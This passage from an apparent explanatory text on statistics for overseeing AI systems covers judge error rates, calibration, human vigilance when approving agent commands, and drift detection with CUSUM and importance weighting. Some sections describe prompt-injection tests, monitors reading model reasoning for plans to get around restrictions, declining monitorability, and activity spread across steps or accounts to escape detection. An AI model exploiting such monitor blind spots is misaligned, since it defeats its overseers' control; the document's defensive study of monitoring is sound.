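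### Counting faults with an imperfect judge

Organisations also use language models as judges to estimate how often a system fails. If a judge has hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the share q of outputs that it flags is pH + (1 − p)F. Solving for the base rate gives:

p = (q − F) / (H − F)

In the chatbot example, q is 1.0445 per cent, and the formula returns the correct base rate of 0.05 per cent. But if the company wrongly believes that F is 1.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the formula gives a negative base rate, which is impossible. Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small error in F can outweigh all the real faults. To measure a rare fault with this judge, the company would need to know F very precisely. Testing the judge on 10,000 acceptable outputs would not be enough, since a measured rate of 1 per cent would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

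Comparisons between groups are more robust. If the judge has the same hit rate H and false-alarm rate F in two groups, and the true rates of the flagged behavior are p₁ and p₂, the groups' flag rates differ by (p₁ − p₂)(H − F). The judge's errors shrink the difference but do not reverse it, as long as H exceeds F.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares harm in sessions where users approved commands manually with harm in auto mode sessions. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The model's grading errors could account for much of either percentage, but they would not produce the gap on their own if they were equally common in both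 groups. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve commands manually may work on riskier projects, in which case the classifier would explain less of the gap.

### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90 per cent

A monitor often produces a score between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability. It can be read as one only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Formally, for every score s:

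P(fault | score = s) = s

If a calibrated monitor gives 100 outputs a score of 0.9, about 90 of them should be faulty.

Calibration is different from sensitivity. A monitor that gave every chatbot answer a score of 0.0005 would be perfectly calibrated, since 0.05 per cent of the answers are faulty, but it would not help an overseer find the faulty ones. Halving every score of a calibrated monitor would make it miscalibrated but leave its d′ unchanged, because the outputs would stay in the same order.

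A change in the base rate can also ruin calibration. Because faults are rare, developers often train monitors on a collection in which half the examples are faulty. If a monitor is calibrated on such a collection, a score of 0.9 there means odds of 9 to 1 that the output is faulty. The odds before seeing any evidence were 1 to 1, so the evidence multiplied them by nine. Among the chatbot's answers, the starting odds are 1 to 1,999. Evidence of the same strength raises them to 9 to 1,999, so a score of 0.9 now corresponds to a fault in about 0.45 per cent of cases, or one in 220.

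A developer who knows both base rates can correct the scores with the same arithmetic. This does not help when the monitor receives a kind of input that was absent from its training data. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a security system for AI agents, describes such a case. The system includes a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The evaluation used 50 legitimate actions, such as writing files and sending emails. When the classifier was active for every type of action, it labelled 14 of the 50 as attacks, each with a confidence of 1.00. Its training examples were suspicious text, and it had not learned to recognise ordinary agent actions.

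If those scores were probabilities, even one such mistake would have been impossible. An overseer who saw only the confidence could not have distinguished these false alarms from definite attacks. By default, *Parallax* sends the affected types of action to another evaluator instead, and in that configuration it blocked none of the 50.

Language models can also state their confidence in words, such as "90 per cent sure". The model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text, so it need not match how often the model is right. To check it, an organisation must collect many answers with the same stated confidence and find out how many were right. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 such answers would typically contain between 84 and 96 correct ones.

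The expected calibration error, a common summary, groups outputs by score and averages the gap between score and observed frequency, weighting each group by its size. This average can be small even when the gap is large among the scores that matter most. Suppose a monitor gives 900 outputs a score of 0.1, of which 90 are faulty, and 100 outputs a score of 0.9, of which 60 are faulty. The expected calibration error is only three percentage points (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30), but the gap is 30 points among the high scores, which an overseer is most likely to act on.

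People may give a precise number more weight than it deserves. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* discusses software that estimates whether a student used AI to write an essay. A result such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise and authoritative even to teachers who know that such tools make mistakes, and it may shape their judgement before they have read the essay closely. The label is also ambiguous because it could mean either the share of the text that AI wrote or the probability that AI wrote any of it.

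### What non-determinism adds

A few safe answers from a generative system prove little, so overseers and testers have to ask how high its failure rate could be, given what they have seen.

The rule of three gives a quick answer when they have seen no failures. If the failure rate is p and trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately:

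p ≈ 3/n

Even 3,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.1 per cent, because a system with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. At 100,000 answers a day, that rate would produce 100 failures, twice as many as in the chatbot example. To rule out the chatbot's rate of 0.05 per cent at the same level of confidence, testers would need 6,000 trials without a failure. By the same rule, the 50 legitimate actions that passed through Parallax's default configuration are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 6 per cent.

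Anthropic's tests of auto mode show why it matters whether trials are independent. The company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude models, and Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. If the trials were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.4 per cent on the attack success rate. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results. If the scenario alone determined the result, the test would amount to 72 trials, and the limit would be about 4 per cent. The true limit is probably between these two figures.

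The rule also applies only under the conditions of the test. The testers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who could adapt to the current models might succeed more often, however many of the old attacks failed.

Monitors built on language models can be non-deterministic too, so a monitor may flag an output on one run but not on another. Averaging scores over several runs removes some of this noise. If half the variance in scores comes from the monitor's own randomness and half from differences between outputs, averaging could multiply d′ by at most √2, or about 1.4, because it removes only the first half. If the classifier in auto mode consistently mistakes a vague request for consent, running it more times won't correct the error.

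### How people respond to alarms and silence

Researchers often measure an overseer's compliance with a monitor (acting when there is an alarm) separately from reliance on it (not acting when there is none). Frequent false alarms tend to reduce compliance. Relias Media's *Improve Clinical Decision Support to Alleviate Frustration* describes hospital software with so many unhelpful alerts that clinicians routinely dismiss them. In the chatbot example, an overseer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 96 per cent of the time. But if overseers investigate only one flag in ten, chosen at random, the monitor and overseers together have a hit rate of 9 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the monitor alone.

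Some research suggests that designers should nevertheless prefer false alarms to misses. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* cites findings that a false alarm typically damages trust less than a miss does. In a pharmacy, a false alarm causes a brief interruption, while after a miss a patient may get the wrong pills. But this compares single mistakes. The chatbot's overseers would face about 1,000 false alarms a day and only five misses, most of which they might never learn about, so false alarms could easily affect trust more in total.

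Overseers can often reasonably rely on the absence of a flag. Only about one in 20,000 of the chatbot monitor's unflagged answers is faulty, so reading them at random would be a poor use of time. But this figure holds only if the monitor works as well as it did in testing. In the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues set, the absence of a flag was nearly worthless as evidence, partly because the classifier never reviewed many of the actions.

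Medical imaging research shows the same dependence on an aid's marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports experiments in which people searched images for rare cancers while software marked suspicious areas. They missed far fewer cancers when the software had marked the right place, but made more false alarms when it had marked a wrong one. The paper interprets these results as over-reliance on the marks. In a comparison between separate experiments, the miss rate was 21 per cent with one way of presenting the marks and 32 per cent with another, with no difference in false alarms.

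People may also miss rare faults because they expect to find none. Even an observer who uses the evidence perfectly can miss them. Such an observer makes the fewest mistakes by flagging an output only if the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely to come from a faulty output as from an acceptable one. For the chatbot this ratio is 1,999. With a d′ of 3.6, the criterion that minimizes mistakes is about 3.9, and the observer misses 31 of the 50 faults. With a d′ of 1, the observer would make the fewest mistakes by never flagging anything. An overseer whose employer rewards overall accuracy therefore has a reason to ignore rare faults, even when a single miss could do more harm than hundreds of false alarms.

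Sensitivity also varies between people. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners had an average detection score of 2.31, compared with 1.32 for novices. An automated aid improved the novices' detection but not the screeners', although the difference between the groups' gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The aid also changed people's response bias, which the study measured separately.

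Overseers may also suffer the lapses in vigilance that Endsley describes. Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode reports an experiment on approving commands, where people must respond regularly but rarely need to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

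Adding the testers to the classifier would have made little difference. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so together the two would have stopped 89.6 per cent.

This is strong evidence that routine approval catches few dangerous commands, but it doesn't establish why. The testers might have been unable to recognise the danger, or might have stopped reading. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the experiment, so d′ can't be calculated for either side. In ordinary use, people reject about 3 per cent of permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at the same rate, their d′ would have been about 0.8. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and those who saw 50 requests may have differed from those who saw fewer. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, has a commercial interest in auto mode.

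### Highly reliable decision aids

Human review can make a very accurate system's results worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on highly reliable decision aids. People usually do better with such an aid than without it, but often worse than the aid would have done alone. The article mentions studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and fake reviews. It suggests that people want to contribute, underestimate the system's accuracy, and trust human judgement more than a machine's.

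The base rate explains why this is hard to avoid. Suppose an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects half of its 50 errors but also overturns 5 per cent of its correct decisions. The reviewer removes 25 errors and adds about 48, so accuracy falls from 95 to about 93 per cent. If e is the aid's error rate, reviewing improves accuracy only when:

P(overturn | aid wrong) / P(overturn | aid right) > (1 − e) / e

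If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one to reduce the total number of errors. If the aid is right 99 per cent of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. So the more reliable the aid is, the better the reviewer must be at recognising its errors. This calculation counts all errors equally, so a reviewer who prevents a few very harmful ones may still be worth having even if the total doesn't fall.

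*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. The help improved their accuracy, especially among those who trusted the system, but both groups remained, on average, less accurate than the system alone. Participants who trusted the system were also more likely to accept its wrong decisions, which made them less useful as a check on its errors.

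*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* similarly concludes that people tend to follow some of an aid's advice and add their own judgement, usually giving the advice too much or too little weight. It recommends combining people with decision aids only when their abilities complement each other. A hiring manager who listens to the original interview can complement the fit score, because the recording may contain an answer that the transcript lost. The manager has little basis for overturning the score without information beyond it.

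## Drifting signals: detecting change, and when a signal changes its meaning

A monitor's hit rate, false-alarm rate and calibration can change after someone measures them, even if the monitor's code stays the same. The AI system's error rate can change too. Overseers have to tell these changes apart from normal fluctuation. They also have to know whether a figure still means what it used to, because a change in the monitor can make a stable system look worse or hide that a system is failing.

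### Three kinds of drift

Suppose a company uses a classifier to send each customer's message, x, to the department that should handle it, y. P(x) is the mix of incoming messages, P(y) is the share of messages that belong to each department, and P(y | x) is the probability that a given message belongs to each department.

- Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the company expands abroad and receives more messages in languages other than English.
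- Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Before Christmas, twice as many messages might be about late deliveries, although each kind of message reads as it did before.
- Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). For example, the company moves refunds for damaged goods from the billing department to the returns department, so the same message now belongs somewhere else.

These types can overlap. Suppose the words "not here yet" appear in 30 per cent of messages about deliveries and 10 per cent of all others. If 20 per cent of messages are about deliveries, a message with these words is about a delivery 43 per cent of the time (0.06 / 0.14). If the share of delivery messages rises to 40 per cent, the figure rises to 67 per cent (0.12 / 0.18), so label shift has changed P(y | x) too. Treating label shift separately is still useful, because a developer who knows the new shares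 can correct the model's probabilities. After the refunds move, the developer can't make such a correction without new information about which department is right.

A change in inputs does not always do harm. Suppose the classifier misroutes 1 per cent of messages in English, which make up 90 per cent of the total, and 11 per cent of the rest. Its overall error rate is 2 per cent (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11). If the share of messages in other languages doubles to 20 per cent, the error rate rises to 3 per cent. But if customers start writing shorter messages on their phones, the classifier may sort them just as well, and the error rate would stay at 2 per cent. An alarm that measures only how far the inputs have moved can't distinguish these cases. Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that common measures of the distance between two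 sets of inputs did not reliably predict a classifier's accuracy on the new set.

A change can also do harm without altering the inputs. Suppose 1 per cent of messages ask for refunds on damaged goods, and the classifier has always sent them correctly to billing. When the returns department takes over these refunds, the error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent overnight. The messages, the classifier's decisions and its confidence stay the same, so no statistic calculated from them can be used to detect the change.

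Real cases are less clear-cut. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* describes a test of an unchanged model on 152 new patients. Neither the model's six inputs nor the rate of severe thirst differed significantly from the development data, and the model still ranked patients well. But its predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. The calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when predictions are too extreme, was 0.58. The poor calibration could be due to concept drift, but 152 patients are too few to rule out a change in the inputs, and the model may have been overconfident from the start.

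### How CUSUM accumulates evidence

When labels are available, overseers can monitor the error rate directly. The Shewhart chart, an early method from industrial quality control, compares the latest observation or batch with a fixed limit. It ignores earlier observations, so it can miss a small but lasting rise for a long time. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), devised by the statistician E. S. Page, adds up evidence over many cases. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes both methods.

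Suppose the message classifier normally has an error rate of 2 per cent, and the company wants to know if it rises to 3 per cent. Employees check 50 randomly chosen messages a day. CUSUM then works as follows:

1. Give each checked message a score ℓ, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the result is at an error rate of 3 per cent than at 2 per cent. An error scores ln(0.03/0.02) = 0.405, and a correct decision scores ln(0.97/0.98) = −0.0103.
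2. Add the score to a running total W, but don't let the total fall below zero. In symbols, Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)), with W₀ = 0.
3. Raise an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

At an error rate of 2 per cent the scores average −0.0019, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 3 per cent they average +0.0022, so the total tends to climb. The floor at zero stops a long good period from hiding a later bad one. Without it, the total would be about −19 after 10,000 cases at 2 per cent, and would need almost 9,000 cases at 3 per cent to return to zero.

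*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives an equivalent rule that is easier to picture. Each error adds 1 to the total, and every case, right or wrong, subtracts a reference value k. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, k is 0.0247. The total is the number of errors since it was last zero, minus the number expected over the same cases at an error rate of 2.47 per cent.

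Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The average run length to false alarm is the average number of cases before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of cases between a real change and the alarm. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the mean of a noisy series rose at the 500th observation by a tenth of its standard deviation, too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change after 60 more observations. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

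According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden showed that CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay in detecting a change as false alarms become very rare, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by the same criterion. The basic result assumes that cases are independent and that the error rates before and after the change are known.

### A rise from 2 to 3 per cent

The company could instead use a fixed-sample test, in which it checks a set number of messages once and asks whether they contain too many errors for a rate of 2 per cent. Suppose it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rate of 3 per cent. The number of labelled messages it needs is:

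n = ((1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / 0.01)² ≈ 1,400

Collecting 1,400 labels at 50 a day takes 28 days. The company would raise an alarm if it found at least 37 errors. It would expect 28 errors at the old error rate and 42 at the new one.

For CUSUM, Xie and colleagues give a first-order formula. If α is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms per case and D is the average score per case after the change, then a threshold of |ln α| gives:

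average delay ≈ |ln α| / D

If the company allows one false alarm per 10,000 cases, CUSUM's delay is about 4,200 cases (9.21 / 0.0022), or 83 days. That is three times the test's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable. The test's figure assumes that all 1,400 messages arrived after the change, so the company would have to know when to start counting. The company also performs the test only once, whereas CUSUM runs indefinitely and has to keep false alarms rare for as long as nothing changes.

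The first-order formula also greatly overstates the delay in this case, because it becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. A closer approximation for a threshold of about h is:

average run length to false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0019

average delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / 0.0022

By this approximation, a threshold of 9.21 would cause a false alarm only once in about five million cases. The company asked for one in 10,000, and a threshold of about 3 is enough for that. The average delay is then about 1,000 cases, or 20 days.

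For a fairer comparison, suppose the company repeats the test on every new block of 1,400 messages. If nothing changes, one test in 20 raises a false alarm, or one per 28,000 messages. After a real change, detection takes about 1,750 messages on average, because the test sometimes misses the rise and the change can happen in the middle of a block.

| Method | Cases per false alarm | Average delay in cases | Average delay in days |
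|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test | 28,000 | 1,750 | 35 |
| CUSUM, same false-alarm rate | 28,000 | 1,400 | 28 |
| CUSUM, more false alarms allowed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 |

CUSUM is faster at the same false-alarm rate, but it still takes weeks. If the company receives 5,000 messages a day and the alarm comes after 20 days, the classifier will have misrouted about 1,000 extra messages by then. Checking 100 messages a day instead of 50 would halve this number. Changing the detector would help less, unless the new one used other evidence.

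CUSUM can also perform badly when its assumptions are wrong. If the error rate rises only to 2.4 per cent, the average score is still slightly negative, so an alarm may take a very long time. False alarms are more frequent than the formula predicts when errors arrive in clusters, for instance because one confusing advertisement prompts dozens of similar messages.

Window-based detectors don't require the company to specify the new error rate in advance. ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", keeps a window of recent results and compares the older results in it with the newer ones. If the difference is too large to be chance, it signals a change and drops the older results.

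### Late, missing and altered ground truth

These methods need labels (the true outcomes) to identify which decisions were wrong. Much of the research on concept drift assumes that each label arrives immediately after the prediction, as Tan, Shih and Yang (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*. Any delay in the labels adds to the detection delay. If a model predicts whether a patient will enter hospital within 90 days, nobody can confirm a correct "no" until the 90 days have passed. A detector that needs 20 days' worth of labels would then raise its alarm about 110 days after the change.

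Missing labels cause a different problem, because the labeled cases may not be typical. Suppose the company counts a message as misrouted only if the customer complains. When an employee forwards a misrouted message to the right department, the customer has no reason to complain. The measured error rate would then fall if employees forwarded more of these messages, even if the classifier didn't improve.

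People's responses to a prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports on a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The missed-appointment rate was 4.3 percentage points lower among patients whom staff had contacted beforehand. This comparison doesn't prove that the contact was the reason. But if it was, some correct warnings look like false alarms in the records because staff contacted the patients and they attended. The model will then appear less accurate as the hospital gets better at responding to its warnings.

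Random checks by people avoid some of these problems, but they cost money and can't reveal outcomes that haven't happened yet. The company also has to decide how often to carry them out. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question.

### Estimating performance without labels

Some methods estimate a model's current performance from old labels and new, unlabelled inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one of them, importance weighting. It recalculates the old error rate but gives more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common:

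estimated error rate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × errorᵢ, where w(x) = P_now(x) / P_then(x)

Here errorᵢ is 1 if the model got old case i wrong and 0 otherwise. In the message example, other languages rose from 10 to 20 per cent of messages, so each old message in another language gets a weight of 2 and each one in English gets 0.89 (0.8 / 0.9). The estimated error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, which matches the true rate. The company would learn this as soon as it noticed the new mix of languages, without checking any new messages.

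Importance weighting assumes that P(y | x) hasn't changed. If the returns department takes over refunds, the mix of messages stays the same, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 2 per cent, although the true rate is 3 per cent. The method also fails if the new inputs have no counterpart in the old data. If the old messages in other languages were all in French and the new ones are in Polish, the error rate of 11 per cent may no longer apply.

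Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proposes Average Thresholded Confidence. If the classifier was right about 98 per cent of the old labelled messages, the company finds the confidence level that 98 per cent of them exceeded. If only 97 per cent of new messages exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 97 per cent. Guillory and colleagues instead used the difference in a model's confidence between the old and new data. On several realistic image datasets, this reduced estimation error by more than 46 per cent compared with other methods.

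These results show that confidence can be informative, but they can't guarantee that it will be informative for the next change. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* shows that no method can estimate accuracy in general without assumptions about the classifier or the shift. The refunds example shows why, because the unlabelled data look exactly the same whether billing or returns is responsible. Any method must therefore give the same estimate in both cases, but the classifier's accuracy differs, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one.

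Researchers have tried to weaken these assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few features to change together. It also lists requirements of earlier methods, such as advance knowledge of which features have shifted, the new distribution of labels, or access to the model's internals. A company that buys its classifier from a vendor may have none of these.

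A small number of new labels can help. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes a method for gradual shifts. The method estimates its own uncertainty and uses a limited number of new labels to reduce it. It also depends on the shift being gradual, and a reorganisation can change the right answers overnight. Checking a random sample of messages would eventually reveal the change to refunds. About one in 100 checked messages would be a refund request in the wrong department, so employees checking 50 a day would find one every two days on average.

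Label-free estimates are therefore more useful as warnings than as reassurance. If the estimate gets worse, the company has a reason to check more messages. A stable estimate shows only that the kinds of change the method can detect have probably not happened.

### Evidence from deployed systems

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, gave early evidence that models tend to get worse with age. They studied four standard types of model on datasets from healthcare operations, transportation, finance and weather. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that they found degradation in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this figure doesn't estimate how many AI tools in pathology will degrade. The same caution applies to other products because, as *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*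 notes, most studies of performance over time have used research or registry data instead of predictions made in live use.

A much larger study examined a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to score more than five million veterans for their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Several of its operations treat the top 10 per cent as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the year-end scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with patients' outcomes. They found that the share of high-risk patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent. They estimate that the rise in the false-alarm rate over this period corresponded to 18,288 additional false alarms.

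Most of the fall in the share of correct flags seems to come from a lower base rate, as the proportion of patients who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate had stayed at their 2016 levels, this alone would have reduced the share of correct flags to about 15 per cent. Nineteen inputs also shifted markedly, but retraining the model without the inputs that Kolla and colleagues associated with drift did not reduce the drift. An overseer who watched only the inputs would have noticed a change but might have misidentified its cause.

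Because the score is a rank, the tool flags about 10 per cent of patients every year, however healthy they are, so the number of flags could not have revealed the problem. A flag in 2020 looked the same as one in 2016 but was less likely to be right. The drift also affected a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who received palliative care. Its definition had not changed, but fewer of the patients it covered were truly at high risk.

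Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. The fall appeared in the 2019 and 2020 scores, whose 90-day outcomes overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, so it does not fit a regular yearly decline well. The outcome may also have changed in meaning, since patients who avoid hospitals during a pandemic can be as ill as those who went to hospital before it.

Some drift is temporary. The Mount Sinai study covers almost three million predictions of missed appointments over eight months. Patients normally missed 18.8 per cent of appointments, but the rate was 5.5 percentage points higher on average during severe weather. The model also became worse at ranking patients by risk. Its AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from a normal value of 0.646. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who misses an appointment than to one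 who attends, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the worst case, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Retraining it on data from a snowstorm could make its predictions worse when normal weather returns.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organisation, excluding any that developers retrained during the study. Calibration often worsened before the systems' ability to rank patients did. The loss of calibration matters most when staff act on a fixed threshold, such as a predicted risk of 20 per cent.

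Missing inputs and delayed data also gave warning before overseers could have learned the patients' outcomes. These signals were more closely related to the decline than changes in the patient population were. They are easy to collect and don't need labels, but they can also come from a fault in the computer system that has no effect on predictions. The study is observational and covers only four anonymised systems, so it can't establish how often these signals would give warning elsewhere.

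*Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* reports that a deployed model for predicting how long surgery will last showed no measurable decline in performance over 10 months, even though the period included the high staff turnover between academic years. This model is unusually easy to monitor because the actual duration is known as soon as the operation ends.

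Researchers have more evidence about drift itself than about whether drift detectors work in practice. Hospitals and researchers have begun to try these detectors, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites studies that apply CUSUM to medical AI. But of the 78 sources Naveed and colleagues found that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 contain an offline or controlled one, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where it comes mostly from outside the academic literature and from vendors' claims.

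### When the baseline moves

A drift detector compares current behaviour with a baseline, which can itself drift. Suppose the message classifier's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every month. The company checks about 1,500 messages a month and compares each month with the one before. Chance alone typically makes two months differ by about 0.5 points, so the comparison is very unlikely to reveal the rise. After ten months the error rate has gone from 2 to 3 per cent.

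If the company had kept the original 2 per cent as its baseline, the tenth month's rate would have been more than two standard errors above it. But a fixed baseline can also become misleading. If the company starts accepting messages in ten new languages, an error rate of 3 per cent may be the best anyone can achieve, and overseers learn nothing new from an alarm that never stops. A company can keep both a fixed and a moving baseline, and record who resets the moving one, when and why, to discourage people from resetting it just to silence an alarm.

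Automatic methods can move the baseline without anyone deciding to move it. ADWIN drops its older results after it detects a change, so the new error rate becomes the baseline even if nobody has fixed the cause. The veterans' risk score ranks each patient against the current population, so a general change in health does not show in the ranks.

### When the judge or the criteria change

When a language model judges a system's outputs, replacing the judge can change the measured error rate even if the system stays the same. Suppose 2 per cent of a chatbot's answers are faulty. A judge with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent flags 2.8 per cent of all answers (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01). A new judge with a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent flags 3.9 per cent. An overseer who didn't know about the new judge might conclude that the chatbot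 had become much worse.

A better judge can also hide a real decline in quality. Suppose the new judge has the same hit rate of 90 per cent but a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent. If the share of faulty answers rises from 2 to 3 per cent at the same time, the judge still flags 2.8 per cent of answers (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.001), so the flagged share stays the same even though faults have increased by half.

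The organisation can separate the two changes by storing a set of old answers and having both judges grade it. Because the answers are identical, any difference in the results comes from the judges. This requires access to the old judge, so an organisation that rents its judge from a vendor should record the exact version and grade the stored set before the vendor withdraws that version. The organisation also needs some human labels to determine which judge is right when the two disagree.

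Human graders change too. People often discover what they care about only by looking at examples. Someone grading a chatbot's answers about medicines might at first accept an answer that omits a possible side effect. After reading several such answers, the grader might decide the omission is a serious fault and mark answers down for it from then on. The new criterion may well be better, but if the grader works through the answers in date order, the chatbot will seem to get worse from the point where the grader became stricter.

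Mixing old and new answers in random order prevents this, because a change in the grader then affects both periods equally. If grading happens month by month, the organisation can ask the grader to re-mark some old answers without seeing the original marks. Suppose a grader found 20 faults among 1,000 answers in January and finds 30 among the same answers in June, including the original 20. If the grader's criteria had not changed, the chance that all ten changed marks would go in that direction is only about 1 in 1,000. If the June answers were a different set of 1,000, a rise from 20 to 30 faults could easily be chance. Once a change in criteria is clear, the organisation has to grade both periods by the same standard before it can compare them.

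### When a new model makes an old signal less informative

A signal can also lose its value when the developer replaces the AI system. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and overseers can read it for signs of a problem, such as a plan to get around a restriction. Monitorability is how well an overseer or automated monitor can use this reasoning to detect what the model is doing. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased for its model GPT-6 Astra.

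When this happens, the number of flags no longer has the same meaning. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches 90 per cent of forbidden actions by one version and 45 per cent by the next. If the new version attempts twice as many forbidden actions, the monitor will catch the same number as before. If it attempts the same number, the monitor will catch half as many, and the new version will look safer than it is. An overseer can't tell from the flags alone whether the model behaves better or its reasoning has become less revealing.

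Developers can investigate by retesting the monitor on each new version of the model, using staged tasks where they know from other evidence whether the model did something forbidden. The hit rate on staged tasks may differ from the rate in real use, but a sharp fall would be a reason to stop comparing flag counts between versions. Overseers can also use signals that don't depend on the model's reasoning. For example, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode judges the agent's actions without its explanations, so it would not lose information just because the reasoning became less revealing.

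## Signals that appear only in aggregate

An automated monitor can classify every case correctly and still miss a fault that appears only across many cases, each acceptable on its own. Rules often apply to a total or a comparison rather than a single act. A million identical emails to strangers are spam, even though any one of them would be ordinary if sent alone. Equal treatment depends on how decisions compare with each other, so no single decision can satisfy or breach it.

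### From single steps to whole populations

Overseers can look for such patterns at four levels. The lowest is the step, meaning one action by an AI agent or one answer from a chatbot. An agent's click on an advertisement looks the same whether the agent is testing a web page or helping to charge the advertiser for false visits.

The trajectory is the level above the step: the whole sequence of steps that an agent takes on one task. An agent might open a list of customers, compress it and upload the compressed file to a public website. A company may permit each of these steps, since its employees do all three every day, but together they publish the customers' details.

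The overseer reads many tasks from the same user or account together. Anyone might ask a chatbot for a restaurant review in the voice of a satisfied customer, but an account that asks for 400 such reviews of the same restaurant is probably producing fake reviews.

The highest level is the population, which includes everyone who uses the system or is affected by it. If 50 accounts each ask for eight reviews of the same restaurant, no account stands out, but the restaurant still gets 400 reviews. Bias in hiring also belongs at this level, because it is a difference between groups of applicants.

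Overseers will miss a pattern if they look below the level at which it forms, so people who want to avoid detection can spread their activity over more accounts. But to look at a higher level, overseers must join more records, wait for more cases and usually keep less detail about each one.

### How many applicants it takes to see a bias

In the hiring system that Gaube and colleagues describe, faulty evaluations may go unnoticed because the hiring manager has many applicants and little time for each. Suppose that, with the system in use, 30 per cent of native English speakers are invited, compared with 27 per cent of equally suitable applicants with another first language. More time per applicant would not help the manager find such a small bias, because no single rejection reveals it.

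A technician can compare the two invitation rates, p₁ and p₂. The number of applicants needed in each group is approximately:

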